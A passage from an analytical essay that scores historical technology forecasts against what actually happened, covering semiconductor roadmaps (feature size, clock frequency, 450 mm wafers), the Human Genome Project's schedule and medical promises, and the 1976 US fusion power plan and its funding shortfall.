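|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Feature size of 0.18 microns in 2001 | Reached in 1999; 0.13 microns in 2001 |
| 1992 | Feature size of 0.10 microns in 2007 | 0.065 microns in 2007 |
| 1992 | 16 gigabits on a memory chip in 2007 | 2 gigabits in volume production |
| 1994 | 300 mm wafers from the 2001 generation | Factories began the change in 2001 |
| 2001 | Memory half-pitch of 65 nm in 2007 | 65 nm |
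| 2001 | Processor half-pitch of 22 nm in 2016 | About 26 nm |
| 2001 | 8.8 billion transistors on a high-performance processor in 2016 | 7.2 billion on Intel's 22-core Xeon |
| 2001 | Clock of 6.7 GHz in 2007 | 4.7 GHz |
| 2001 | Clock of 11.5 GHz in 2010 | 5.2 GHz |
| 2001 | Clock of 28.8 GHz in 2016 | About 5 GHz |
| 2005 | Clock of 39.7 GHz in 2016 | About 5 GHz |
| 2001 | 450 mm wafers in volume production by 2013 | Never happened |
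| 2003 | Extreme ultraviolet lithography in 2009 | Volume use in 2019 |
| 2005 | Extreme ultraviolet lithography in 2011 | Volume use in 2019 |

The early editions consistently predicted that feature sizes would shrink more slowly than they did. The 1994 edition forecast 0.13-micron features for 2004, the 1997 edition for 2003 and the 1999 edition for 2002. Those features arrived in 2001. Each revision moved the date earlier, but not early enough, and anyone who noticed the pattern could have improved on the roadmap by assuming that the next revision would move it earlier again.

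Simply extending the existing trend would also have given a better forecast for 2007 than the 1992 roadmap did. Features had been shrinking by about 30% every three years, and continuing at that rate from 0.5 microns in 1992 gives 0.084 microns in 2007. The roadmap allowed for a slowdown near the end and gave 0.10 microns. The actual figure was 0.065.

The most accurate early forecast was MicroTech 2000, a plan meant to run about one generation ahead of existing forecasts. A government-sponsored workshop drew it up in 1991, before the industry produced its own roadmap. The plan called for 0.25 microns in 1996, 0.18 in 1998 and 0.12 in 2000. The industry reached 0.25 in 1997, 0.18 in 1999 and 0.13 in 2001, so the plan was about a year too early. At the time, according to *International Technology Roadmaps*, people in the industry thought the technology could probably be accelerated but questioned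 whether it was worth the cost.

Smaller features did not always mean more components on each chip. The 1992 roadmap forecast that a memory chip in 2007 would hold 16 gigabits on 1,000 square millimetres of silicon. The 2007 ITRS gives 2 gigabits on 93 square millimetres for chips in volume production. That is 2.3 gigabits per square centimetre, compared with the forecast of 1.7. Memory makers packed bits more tightly than expected, but used the gain to make smaller and cheaper chips. Moore's law usually refers to components per chip, and by that measure memory fell far short of the forecast.

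Some of the figures the roadmap gives for its own year may not be measurements, either. The 2007 edition lists 386 million transistors for a standard processor and 1,106 million for a high-performance one, exactly what the 2001 edition had forecast for 2007. The committee probably carried these numbers over from its model instead of counting transistors on real chips. The forecast of 386 million was still about right, since a new Intel desktop processor of late 2007 had about 410 million. But the 65-nanometre figure for 2007 comes from the same tables, so its exact match with the forecast is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems.

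### New machines that arrived late or never

Lithography can print finer lines with light of a shorter wavelength. In 2001 the most advanced machines were moving to a wavelength of 193 nanometres, and the ITRS predicted that 157 nanometres would come next. It said that light of this kind would be inadequate for half-pitches of 45 nanometres and below, due from 2010. One possible replacement was extreme ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of about 13.5 nanometres, which needs a completely different machine that uses mirrors instead of lenses.

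In 2003 the experts expected extreme ultraviolet machines in 2009, six years ahead. In 2005 they expected them in 2011, still six years ahead. Chip makers began to use them in volume in 2019. Meanwhile the industry gave up on 157-nanometre machines and kept improving its 193-nanometre ones, by putting water between the lens and the wafer and by printing a single layer in several passes. Similarly, a workshop in 1987 had considered X-rays for printing 0.35-micron features, but the industry eventually used ordinary ultraviolet light.

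The experts were therefore roughly right about line widths and wrong about the tools. The committee sensibly said that it was not trying to pick the most likely solutions. Many different inventions can reduce feature size, so a forecast of it can still hold if one of them fails, whereas a forecast date for a particular machine depends on that machine working.

Larger wafers were meant to cut costs by letting a factory make more chips in each pass through its machines. A 450-millimetre wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 300-millimetre one. The 2001 edition put volume production at around 2013, twelve years after the previous change of size. The 2005 edition brought this forward to 2012. In a presentation on the 2009 edition, Allan (2010) put pilot lines in 2012 and production between 2014 and 2016. The leading companies formed a consortium to develop the wafers but wound it up a few years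 later, and factories still use 300-millimetre wafers.

The 2005 ITRS took its 2012 date for 450 mm wafers from an economic model, and the committee explained that the date was mainly a way to make the working groups think about the technical problems. It was hardly a forecast, though few people who saw "450 mm, 2012" in a table would have guessed that.

### Why clocks stopped getting faster

Clock frequencies were on schedule at first. The 2001 edition forecast 1.7 gigahertz for 2001 and 3.1 for 2003, and Intel's Pentium 4 reached 2.0 and 3.2 in those years. The chip reached 3.8 in late 2004, just below the forecast of 4.0. Intel had cancelled its planned 4-gigahertz version a few weeks earlier, and the fastest Pentium 4 of 2005 still ran at 3.8, compared with a forecast of 5.2.

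The reason was heat. A transistor uses power each time it switches, and the power is proportional to

capacitance × voltage² × frequency,

where capacitance is a measure of how much charge the transistor has to move for each volt. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described how engineers could shrink transistors without making the chip hotter. If every dimension and the voltage fall to 0.7 of their old values, capacitance also falls to 0.7 and the frequency can rise by a factor of 1.4. The power per transistor becomes 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about 0.5. Twice as many transistors now fit into the same area, so the heat from each square centimetre stays the same.

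The industry did not follow this recipe exactly. Allan, Edenfeld and colleagues (2002), who worked on the roadmap's design and test chapters, reported in *2001 Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* that voltage had historically fallen to only 0.85 of its previous value in each generation, while frequency had doubled. Power per transistor therefore changed by a factor of 0.7 × 0.85² × 2, or about 1.0. With twice as many transistors in the same area, the heat per square centimetre doubled every generation. Chips had started out cool enough for this to be tolerable for some time.

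Cutting the voltage faster would have helped, but leakage prevented it. A transistor turns on when the voltage on its gate passes a threshold. To run on a lower supply voltage without slowing down, it needs a lower threshold, but then it no longer turns off completely. Lowering the threshold by 0.1 volts lets roughly ten times as much current leak through. Dennard had warned in a 1974 paper that shrinking transistors would not improve this behaviour. Current also began to leak through the insulation under the gate, which by 2001 was less than 2 nanometres thick.

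Designers could choose transistors that leaked less, but these were slower. The roadmap's 2007 edition included three types, and the one with the least leakage had the lowest performance (Semiconductor Digest, *2007 International Technology Roadmap*). Designers could also raise the voltage to reach a higher frequency, but power then rises with the square of the voltage, as Naffziger (2006) noted in a talk on processor design.

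Engineers could still fit more transistors onto a chip, and they used the extra ones for more memory and for several processor cores, each running at about the same speed as before. But if voltage and frequency stay the same, each generation fits twice as many transistors into the same area, each producing about 0.7 times as much heat. Heat per square centimetre therefore rises by about 40% per generation, so designers had to leave more of the chip idle at any moment.

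### When the committee changed its forecast

The experts knew about the problem in 2001. Allan and colleagues calculated that by 2016, processors built with existing methods would exceed the power limits of their packaging by a factor of more than 25. The ITRS listed power management among its main challenges, but its summary tables still gave a clock speed of 28.8 gigahertz for 2016, on the assumption that designers would close the power gap.

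In 2005, a year after Intel had given up on 4 gigahertz, the committee raised its forecast to 9.3 gigahertz for 2007, 15.1 for 2010 and 39.7 for 2016. It calculated these figures from the speed of the transistors, without accounting for heat. It assumed that one clock cycle lasts as long as it takes twelve of the simplest logic circuits to switch one after another. It expected this switching time to fall by 14.7% a year, so the forecast clock frequency rose by 17.2% a year.

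Other rows in the 2005 ITRS made the result less plausible. For 2016, the 2001 tables had combined a 28.8-gigahertz clock with a 0.4-volt supply and a 288-watt limit for a high-performance chip. The 2005 tables combined 39.7 gigahertz with 0.8 volts and 198 watts. Doubling the voltage quadruples the power, and the faster clock adds another 38%, so the same circuits would use about 5.5 times as much power, but the limit was 31% lower. To stay within it, a chip could do only an eighth as much switching in each clock cycle as the 2001 figures allowed.

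In 2007 the committee accepted maximum allowable power as a limit on clock frequency. Earlier editions had mentioned heat only as an obstacle to one way of raising frequency, dividing the processor's work into shorter steps. The 2007 edition reset that year's frequency to 4.7 gigahertz, about half the figure given two years before, and cut the growth rate from about 17% a year to about 8%. The transistor specialists kept their 17% trend for the speed of a single transistor. The lower figure for whole chips came from the design group, which was responsible for the models of clock frequency and power, according to ITRS's *Design* (2007).

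Even the new forecast was too high. Growth of 8% a year from 4.7 gigahertz gives about 9.4 gigahertz in 2016, nearly twice the actual speed. The committee later cut its forecast growth rate again, to about 4% by 2011.

These revisions came too late to be much use. Regular updates should let forecasters correct themselves quickly. The 2005 edition was an obvious opportunity to do so, since its figure of 5.2 gigahertz for that year was well above anything Intel was selling, but the committee seems to have treated the gap as a temporary delay.

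### Did red cells fail more often?

Nobody seems to have published a count. One would show whether experts can tell which of their own conditions are likely to fail. It would have to compare cells the same number of years ahead, because red cells tend to lie further in the future, where any forecast is more likely to be wrong. The tables also don't distinguish the two kinds of red, so they don't show where the experts privately thought a value was unreachable and were right.

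Partial evidence comes from what the experts called the "red brick wall", the point at which red cells began to block further progress. In 1999 they warned that the industry might hit the wall by 2005, at around 100 nanometres. In 2001 they moved the date to 2003, because faster progress meant the industry would reach 100 nanometres sooner. Features kept shrinking past that point, but clock frequency stalled in 2004, largely because of the leakage problems the experts had worried about. They correctly predicted a serious problem, and roughly when it would occur, but they expected it to threaten shrinking itself.

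Most of the inventions that the roadmaps called for did arrive, but a few years late. The 2001 ITRS projected that transistors might need a new insulating material under the gate by around 2005, and Intel introduced one in 2007. It also projected a need by about 2007 for transistors with a new shape, in which the gate controls the current from more than one side. Intel began selling them in 2012.

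### Did the roadmap make itself come true?

A roadmap is self-fulfilling if it comes true partly because people use it to coordinate their work. Chip making is a good candidate because a new generation of chips needs machines and materials from many suppliers at the same time. The 2001 ITRS notes that suppliers typically deliver early versions of their machines two years before production and improved versions one year before. A published date helps suppliers avoid being ready two years too soon, when they would have no customers, or two years late, which would delay everyone else.

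There is good evidence that people used the dates in this way. *International Technology Roadmaps*, whose authors worked at SEMATECH, reports that the roadmap became the consortium's strategic plan and that the American government used it to help set research priorities. After the 1992 edition reported that the industry was neglecting design, testing and packaging, SEMATECH's board started work on them the next year. In 2005 the roadmap's committee accepted "self-fulfilling prophecy" as a partly valid description of the roadmap, since companies had used it to measure themselves against each other.

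Until 2001, the industry reached the roadmap's milestones early. According to the committee, companies treated the published figures as targets to beat, because a company that was merely on schedule would not lead the industry. This made parts of each edition obsolete soon after it appeared. The roadmap may well have sped up progress by giving competitors a common target, but this also made its forecasts less accurate.

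Progress might also have been much the same without a roadmap. The 2005 ITRS notes that memory chips had quadrupled in capacity every three years since the mid-1970s, and for most of that time the industry had no roadmap. It also gives another reason for the faster pace of the late 1990s. Memory chips had been growing larger and more expensive with each generation, so companies shrank the features sooner to keep the chips small. It is hard to say how much the coordination added, because there is no second chip industry that lacked a roadmap to compare with.

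Clock frequency shows the limits of coordination. The same companies went to the same meetings and published targets in the same tables, but frequencies stayed where they were. Agreeing on a date can help a lens maker and a chemical company be ready in the same year, but it does not reduce the current that leaks through a transistor. The stall was partly a choice, since companies might have reached higher frequencies with expensive cooling but added cores because customers got more for their money. The forecasts were still wrong, because they were for products with affordable cooling.

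The 450-millimetre wafer is perhaps a better test, because no law of physics clearly ruled it out and the main difficulty was getting companies to switch at the same time. The roadmap gave a date for the change for more than ten years, but the industry did not make it. The usual explanation is that equipment makers would have had to redesign almost every machine for the few customers large enough to want them. A shared date seems to help most when everyone already expects to gain from meeting it.

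### Answers to the four questions

The feature-size projections depended on the industry solving the problems marked in red and continuing to spend enough on research and factories. The technical condition was clear, at least from 2001, but the financial one had no figure attached except the premise that the market would grow by about 17% a year. The clock-frequency projections also depended on a much lower supply voltage.

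The technical conditions for smaller features held well enough, sometimes through a substitute, but the market premise failed badly. Chip sales were expected to pass $135 billion in 1995, and growth of 17% a year from that level would have taken them to almost $900 billion in 2007. They reached about $256 billion. The supply voltage did not fall as planned either. The forecast for 2007 was 0.7 volts in the 2001 edition, and four years later the committee had raised it to 1.1.

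The projected feature sizes arrived early until 2001 and roughly on time after that. This happened with far less market growth than the experts had assumed and without extreme ultraviolet machines, so neither was as necessary as it had seemed. Clock frequencies fell far short of the projections after 2004, and the larger wafers never arrived.

The roadmaps' link between conditions and outcomes was right for feature size, but the successes of the different editions count as little more than one, because each edition extended the same trend. The link is harder to judge for clock frequency, because voltage did not fall as far as the roadmaps assumed. A rough calculation can separate the error in the assumed voltage from any error in the link itself. Power rises with the square of the voltage, so a chip that needs 1.1 volts instead of 0.7 can run at only about 40% of the planned frequency within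 the same power limit. This reduces the forecast for 2007 from 6.7 gigahertz to 2.7, a little below what desktop processors achieved. For 2016, with about 1 volt instead of 0.4, the forecast falls from 28.8 gigahertz to 4.6, which is very close to the actual figure. The calculation ignores leakage and assumes that the rest of the chip was as planned, but it suggests that nearly all of the error came from the voltage.

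This does not excuse the forecast, because transistor voltage was the chip experts' own subject and they had forecast it in the same set of tables. By contrast, when a parliament refuses to fund a reactor, the engineers who drew up the roadmap can fairly say that politics is outside their expertise.

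## A funded programme that finished: the Human Genome Project

The planners of the Human Genome Project also needed money from a legislature, and they got most of what they asked for. A genome is an organism's complete set of DNA, a long molecule built from four chemical units called bases. Sequencing a genome means working out the order of its bases, and the human genome has about 3 billion. In 1990 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Department of Energy (DOE) began a 15-year programme to sequence it, with partners in Britain, Japan and elsewhere. In April 2003 they announced that they had finished, more than two years early.

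The forecast for the whole project was therefore good, but several early milestones slipped, and the "finished" sequence lacked about 8% of the genome. Predictions about the genome's effect on medicine by 2010 were much less accurate.

### The promises of 1988 and 1990

The roadmap began with *Mapping and Sequencing the Human Genome* (1988), a National Research Council report by a committee of biologists under Bruce Alberts. The committee asked for $200 million a year for 15 years, or $3 billion, on top of existing biology budgets. It wanted laboratories to start with maps of recognisable landmarks along the DNA and to leave large-scale sequencing until it was cheaper.

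At the time, a skilled worker could produce 50,000 to 100,000 bases of finished sequence a year, at a cost of $1 to $2 per base. Even at the faster rate, sequencing the human genome would have taken 30,000 person-years. The committee expected the project to employ 1,200 to 1,500 people, so the work would have taken at least 20 years even if all of them did only sequencing. The plan therefore relied on two fivefold improvements in methods, or 25-fold in total. The committee hoped for a capacity of 1 billion bases a year by 2000.

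Two years later, NIH and DOE's *Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance* (1990) set goals for the first five years, to September 1995. The agencies assumed that funding would quickly reach $200 million a year and then rise with inflation. They put the current cost of sequencing at $2 to $5 a base, more than twice the 1988 estimate, and aimed for 50 cents. Until the cost fell that far, they would not consider sequencing even one whole human chromosome. They admitted it was "by no means certain" that improving existing methods would be enough, and promised to fund new ones too. Few roadmaps set a technical condition this easy to check, or explain beforehand what will be done if it isn't met.

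### Three plans and their results

The agencies replaced this plan in 1993, two years before it expired, and replaced its successor in October 1998. In 1993, *A New Five-Year Plan for the U.S. Human Genome Project* (Collins and Galas) reported that the work was on or ahead of schedule. Francis Collins had just taken over the NIH programme, which he led until the project ended. The 1998 plan moved the completion date from 2005 to 2003 and added a rough draft, due in 2001.

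Most of the final results in the table below come from DOE's *U.S. Human Genome Project Research Goals*. A centimorgan is a unit of distance on a genetic map, equal to about 1 million bases on average.

| Plan | Goal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Capacity of 1 billion bases a year by 2000 | About 90 million a year in 1998; over 1.4 billion by November 2002 |
| 1990 | Genetic map with markers 2 to 5 centimorgans apart by 1995 | 1 centimorgan apart, September 1994 |
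| 1990 | Physical map with a marker every 100,000 bases by 1995 | October 1998 |
| 1990 | 50 cents a base by 1995 | About 50 cents at the large centres in 1998 |
| 1990 | 10 million bases of human DNA by 1995 | In 1993 planners expected to miss it |
| 1993 | 80 million bases from all organisms by September 1998 | 291 million by October 1998 |
| 1998 | Draft of 90% of the genome by the end of 2001 | June 2000 |
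| 1998 | 25 cents a base and 500 million bases a year by 2003 | Under 9 cents and over 1.4 billion, November 2002 |
| 1998 | Complete sequence by the end of 2003 | April 2003, with 92% of the genome |

The project's record looked fairly unimpressive in 1995. The genetic map was early, but the physical map and the cost of sequencing were about three years behind schedule. Participants at a 1993 planning meeting already thought they would probably miss the goal for human DNA, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory. From 1998 onwards, nearly everything came early.

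The official announcement in 2003 carried the line "All Goals Achieved". It measured the project mostly against the latest version of each goal, and it listed the physical map without its original target date of 1995. Collins and Galas had also dropped the 1990 goal of training 600 scientists a year, because there were not enough places to train them. Frequent revision is sensible management, but scoring a roadmap only against its last revision makes it look better than it was.

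The 1988 committee's long-range estimate proved more accurate than the five-year goals. The committee had planned for a 25-fold improvement in the cost of a finished base. Between 1990 and 2002 that cost fell from $2–5 to under 9 cents, an improvement of at least 22-fold and perhaps more than 50-fold.

### Late money, then extra money

Congress did not provide $200 million a year as quickly as the planners had assumed. Collins and Galas listed needs of $1,030 million for fiscal years 1991 to 1995, but the yearly figures in DOE's *Budget* add up to $881 million, or 86% of that. In late 1993 Collins told BioWorld that sequencing had to become 100 times faster to meet the 2005 deadline, and that "the roadblock in sequencing is now money."

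Funding then grew every year, passing $200 million in 1995 and reaching $304 million in 1998 and $437 million in 2003, well above the original request even after inflation. The earlier shortage may explain some of the early delays, since Collins and Galas complained that new technology development was short of funds. It probably does not explain all of them, because a programme with 86% of its money would not normally take eight years to do five years' work.

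*International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (NHGRI and DOE, 2003) gives the final cost as $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, compared with the $3 billion the agencies had first told Congress. (NHGRI, the National Human Genome Research Institute, is the part of NIH that ran the project.) The official figure seems to cover only American spending, because the American budgets for 1990 to 2003 add up to about $3.7 billion before any correction for inflation. In 1998 NIH and DOE expected to produce just 60 to 70% of the human sequence, with most of the rest coming from the Sanger Centre in England, which the Wellcome Trust, a charity, paid for. The Americans thus spent 10% less than planned, while other countries did about a third of the sequencing.

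But the budget also paid for more than the human sequence, including work on mice, worms and flies and studies of ethics and law. Some of this work went far beyond the plan. For example, researchers catalogued 3.7 million common differences between people's genomes, when the goal was 100,000. On balance, the project cost roughly what its planners had said it would.

### What "finished" meant

The draft of June 2000 covered 90% of the genome and had about 150,000 gaps. For the 2003 version, the agencies defined "finished" as fewer than one error in 10,000 bases, with no gaps except where existing technology could not reliably read the DNA. The result covered 99% of the regions that contain genes, against a goal of 95%, and had fewer than 400 gaps. It covered less of the genome as a whole, 92% according to NHGRI's later fact sheet, *Human Genome Project*.

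The missing parts were mostly long stretches of repeated patterns. Machines at the time read several hundred bases at once, and a computer joined the pieces by matching their overlapping ends. In a repetitive stretch, thousands of pieces look almost the same, so the computer could not determine where each one belonged. Researchers needed machines that could read tens of thousands of bases at once, which came into general use only in the 2010s.

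On March 31, 2022, the Telomere-to-Telomere consortium announced the first human genome without gaps, which added nearly 200 million bases. It still had no Y chromosome, because it came from a cell line without one. The same group completed the sequence of a Y chromosome in 2023.

It seems too harsh to say that the project missed its 2005 date by 17 years, although it did if the goal was every base, as the 1988 committee's phrase "complete nucleotide sequence" suggests. The planners wrote in 1998, before the deadline, that some gaps might be impossible to close. The agencies said in 2003 that the missing regions appeared to contain very few genes, and they were right, since the DNA newly read in 2022 held only about 100 probable protein-coding genes, out of roughly 20,000. The finished sequence was also ten times more accurate than the 1988 committee had required.

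Still, this definition is generous, because it excuses whatever current technology cannot do. It works here because the agencies published how much they had left out. Collins told The Scientist that almost everyone who consulted the sequence would find what they were looking for, which is a good test of usefulness but not of completeness.

### Why it kept its schedule

Anyone could measure the project's progress by dividing the number of bases in the public databases by the genome's 3 billion. Planners also knew the size of the job from the start. In 1990 they expected to find 50,000 to 100,000 genes, several times too many, but this made no difference to the schedule because the work depended on the number of bases.

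More importantly, a working method already existed, which Frederick Sanger and his colleagues had published in 1977. The method is to make copies of a piece of DNA that stop at different bases, sort the copies by length, and read the last base of each. The project used this method to the end, with fluorescent dyes instead of radioactive labels, robots to prepare the samples, and machines that sorted the copies in thin tubes instead of slabs of gel. The 1990 plan included the thin tubes among several new ideas that the agencies hoped would help. Some of the others, such as reading DNA with scanning microscopes, contributed little.

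The biologist David Baltimore estimated in the mid-1980s that sequencing the genome would take 100 years. According to *Notes from a Revolution*, in Issues in Science and Technology, this would have been about right if the technology had stayed as it was in 1985. The planners needed a known process to become much cheaper, which is less risky than needing a process that nobody has yet made work.

The work was also easy to divide. As the 1988 committee pointed out, different laboratories could take different chromosomes, unlike in many physics projects of the same size. If one laboratory fell behind, the others could carry on. Biologists could use each piece as soon as it was ready. A project like this is easier to rescue with extra money, because doubling the number of machines roughly doubles the output.

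### Did Celera make the difference?

Many people credit competition. In May 1998 Craig Venter, who had worked at NIH, and the instrument maker Perkin-Elmer announced a company, soon named Celera, that would sequence the human genome within three years. Venter planned to skip the maps, break the whole genome into small pieces at random and use computers to reassemble them. Five months later the public project brought its completion date forward to 2003.

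There is some evidence that the project was in trouble before then. A case study for the IBM Center for The Business of Government reports that in the mid-1990s Collins thought the project was falling behind, and that he dramatically changed its scientific strategy and organisation after Celera appeared. By October 1998, eight years into the project, laboratories had finished sequencing only 6% of the human genome.

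But the plan had never called for much human sequence by that point. The 1993 target was 80 million bases from all organisms, and the laboratories had sequenced more than three times that, mostly before Celera could have had any effect. In April 1996 NIH started a trial of large-scale human sequencing at six centres. The centres were to sequence 3% of the genome in two years and then expand to finish it by 2005, according to BioCentury's *National Center for Human Genome Research other research news* (1996). NIH was therefore still working towards the old deadline two years before Celera.

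In October 1998 about 2.8 billion bases remained to be sequenced and capacity was 90 million a year, so at a constant rate the work would have taken about another 31 years. By a rough calculation, capacity had to grow by about 40% a year to meet the original deadline of the end of 2005. It almost doubled every year until late 2002.

Competition from Celera probably explains much of why the project finished two years early. DOE's *Plan Highlights* attributed the 2003 date to better technology, the trial projects and foreign partners, but Collins conceded at the time that the private plans had helped to focus minds. The Wellcome Trust announced a large increase in its funding within days of Venter's announcement. In 1999 the public laboratories also moved the deadline for their draft from the end of 2001 to the spring of 2000, which is hard to explain except as a response to a rival. The faster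 machines that both sides used came from a division of Perkin-Elmer, which would presumably have sold them to the public laboratories even if it had not founded Celera.

Without Celera, the project would more likely than not have finished by 2005, though someone who puts more weight on Collins's worries could reasonably disagree.

### Predictions for medicine

The 1988 committee wrote that detailed maps "should quickly lead to major human health benefits", and in 1990 NIH and DOE expected to "eventually treat" many genetic diseases. Neither prediction had a date, so nobody can score either one. The committee was more cautious elsewhere in its report, warning that the function of most genes would remain unknown for decades after the sequencing.

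In a lecture published in 1999, Collins imagined a 23-year-old smoker with high cholesterol visiting his doctor in 2010. Genetic tests show that the man has a low risk of prostate cancer and Alzheimer's disease but several times the usual risk of colon and lung cancer. He gives up smoking, and his doctor chooses drugs to suit his genes. This scenario was an illustration, but in 2001 Collins and the geneticist Victor McKusick, who had sat on the 1988 committee, forecast that predictive tests would be available for as many as a dozen common conditions by 2010.

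The forecast came true in a narrow sense, because by 2010 several companies were selling tests by post that covered more than a dozen common diseases. But when the US Government Accountability Office sent the same people's DNA to four of these companies that year, the results often conflicted. For example, different companies told one man that his risk of prostate cancer was below average, average or above average.

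Better tests would not have helped much, because the known genetic differences predicted so little. Nina Paynter and colleagues in Boston followed about 19,000 women for 12 years and scored them on 101 genetic variants that earlier studies had linked to heart disease. In 2010 they reported that the score added nothing to predictions based on ordinary risk factors such as blood pressure and cholesterol. Harold Varmus, a former head of NIH, wrote the same year that only a handful of major changes had reached routine medical practice. Collins agreed in an article for the draft's tenth anniversary that the project had so far had modest effects on medicine and had not directly changed most people's health care.

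The tests in Collins's story work only if a few common variants each have a large effect on a person's risk, but this was not among the forecast's stated conditions. Large studies from about 2007 onwards found that hundreds of variants contribute to most common diseases and that a typical one raises the risk by 10 to 50%, which more sequencing could not change.

Medicine did better where a single gene matters a lot. The number of known disease genes rose from fewer than 100 in 1990 to more than 1,400 in 2003. Doctors now choose many cancer drugs by the mutations in a tumour, and since 2019 most people with cystic fibrosis have had an effective drug that acts on the faulty protein. Collins had said in 2000 that a complete transformation of treatment might take another 15 or 20 years, but for most patients treatment still does not depend on their genome.

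### The $1,000 genome

When the project ended, NHGRI called for technology that could sequence any person's genome for less than $1,000. In early 2004, Anderson reported in *NIH offers $1000 genome grant* that sequencing a human-sized genome cost $10–50 million and that NIH hoped to cut the cost by a factor of 10,000 in ten years.

In January 2014, just within the forecast's ten years, Illumina announced a system that could sequence a human genome for $1,000. That price applied only to customers who bought at least ten machines, for about $10 million, and kept them busy. NHGRI's estimates, based on costs at the laboratories it funds, did not fall below $1,000 until about 2019. The forecast was therefore either on time or about five years late, and the cost had fallen at least 10,000-fold.

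The reliability of an old method does less to explain this success. Sanger's technique could not have become cheap enough, and the new machines worked differently, reading millions of short pieces of DNA in parallel. NIH had set a target price without choosing the technology, and it funded many competing approaches, so the forecast could still come true if most of them failed. The goal was also easier than it sounds, because a $1,000 genome is a set of short pieces that a computer compares with the existing reference sequence, and it leaves many repetitive regions unread.

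### Answers to the four questions

| Question | Sequencing | Medicine by 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| What was the condition? | $200 million a year plus inflation for 15 years, and a cost below 50 cents a base | None with a figure; a silent condition that a few common variants have large effects |
| Did it hold? | Funding was 14% short in the first five years and more than enough later; the cost target was about three years late | The genome sequence arrived early, but the silent condition failed |
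| Did the outcome arrive on time? | Yes by the 2003 definition; not until 2022 for every base | Tests were on sale, but few helped patients with common diseases |
| Was the link right? | Yes, with help from foreign funders and a competitor | No, for common diseases |

It seems right to count the miss against Collins and McKusick, just as the mistake about voltage counts against the chip makers. Their forecast rested on an assumption about common variants that turned out to be false, which could be a reason to treat it as void, but the published forecast was not conditional on that assumption. Geneticists were already debating the assumption in 2001, and it concerned genetics, a field in which the two men were among the leading experts.

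## A programme that lost its funding: fusion power since 1976

Unlike the Human Genome Project, which received roughly the money its planners had asked for, the American fusion programme received less than a third. In 1976 ERDA, the federal energy research agency, estimated that a demonstration fusion power plant would begin operating in 1998 if the programme received $15.5 billion over 21 years. Congress provided about $4.5 billion over those years (both figures are in 1978 dollars), and as of late 2026 no country has such a plant.

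The forecast for 1998 was therefore never properly tested. But several of the intermediate machines were funded, and most of those were late or fell short of their goals. This suggests that the plan would have missed its date even with full funding.

Fusion releases energy by joining the nuclei of light atoms. The easiest fuel is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, but it has to reach about 100 million degrees. At that temperature it is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from their nuclei, and no solid wall can hold it. A tokamak, a Soviet invention, uses magnetic fields to hold the plasma in a hollow ring. Researchers usually measure success by the gain, which is the fusion power divided by the power that heats the plasma. They call a gain of 1 breakeven. A power plant needs a gain above 10, according to *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*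 (Rowberg 2000), because it has to run its own equipment and loses much of its heat in making electricity.

### Five budgets and five dates

ERDA's planners knew they could not set their own pace. They wrote that the need for fusion, its priority and its funding were "finally decided by others", so they drew up five schedules, which they called Logics. The costs below are in 1978 dollars.

| Logic | Pace of work | Demonstration reactor | Cost from 1978 |
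|---|---|---|---|
| I | Research at an arbitrary level | Perhaps never | Not given |
| II | Slow growth, with new projects waiting for funds | 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| III | Growth as the research requires | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV | Many problems tackled in parallel | 1993 | $14.8 billion |
| V | Every reasonable request met immediately | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Few roadmaps state the funding they depend on so clearly. The table also lets a reader estimate what the planners would have predicted for a budget other than the one they wanted. Up to a point, a faster programme would cost slightly less, because it would need fewer years of salaries and running costs. Those costs made up $9.0 billion of Logic III's total, while building the demonstration reactor would cost only $1.2 billion.

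Logic III, the reference case, had four machines in its main line. The Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR), at Princeton, would start in mid-1981. A larger machine would follow in 1985, to test either ignition (a plasma hot enough to keep itself going) or a prototype power reactor. An experimental reactor would produce net electricity in 1991, and the demonstration reactor would start in 1998.

This left very little time to learn from one machine before starting the next. Work on the 1985 machine would begin in 1979, two years before TFTR ran, and work on the demonstration reactor would begin the year the experimental reactor started up.

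The dates also depended on technical results. In 1979 the planners were to rate the physics and engineering of tokamaks as good, fair or poor. At Logic III's pace, good results would bring the demonstration reactor forward to 1995, and disappointing ones would delay it to 2005. If both ratings were poor, the planners would reconsider in 1982, and they gave no reactor date for that case. They did not say how likely each rating was. They also needed materials that could survive years of bombardment by neutrons from the plasma, which they asked their engineers to "develop (or invent)".

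### What Congress paid

The next table compares the plan with the actual budget, in millions of 1978 dollars. The last column shows the appropriations Rowberg lists, converted using his inflation adjustment.

| Fiscal year | Logic II | Logic III | Appropriated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 303 | 410 | 325 |
| 1980 | 329 | 528 | 297 |
| 1982 | 403 | 755 | 322 |
| 1984 | 413 | 648 | 303 |
| 1986 | 506 | 794 | 231 |
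| 1988 | 572 | 879 | 190 |
| 1990 | 613 | 746 | 173 |
| 1992 | 682 | 728 | 164 |
| 1994 | 689 | 1,030 | 161 |
| 1996 | 571 | 852 | 108 |
| 1998 | 683 | 654 | 99 |
| All years, 1978–98 | 10,949 | 15,514 | 4,542 |

The real budget was slightly above Logic II in 1978 and 1979. It fell below Logic II in 1980 and never caught up, and by 1998 it was less than a third of its 1978 level. Of the five schedules, this looks most like Logic I.

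*Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (Dean, 2004) made a similar comparison in a chart that became the standard defence of the programme. Dean had chaired the committee that drew up the 1976 plan, so he was partly defending his own forecast. But Rowberg's figures show the same gap, and he worked for the Congressional Research Service, which had no stake in the forecast.

Fusion was popular when ERDA wrote its plan. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, the programme's yearly budget grew almost sixfold in four years, adjusted for inflation. The administration still chose a slower pace than Logic III, and in 1976 officials told a congressional committee that a demonstration reactor could not be ready before 2005 to 2010. The committee called this delay "unacceptable" and added money.

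In 1980 Congress went further and passed the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act, which set 1990 as the target for an engineering test machine and 2000 for a demonstration reactor. Dean describes it as a "$20 billion, 20-year" effort. President Carter signed it on October 7, four weeks before he lost the election. The Act authorised the spending, but Congress has to appropriate money separately each year, and it never appropriated what the Act called for. President Reagan declared the energy crisis over, and from 1985 the fusion budget fell steeply.

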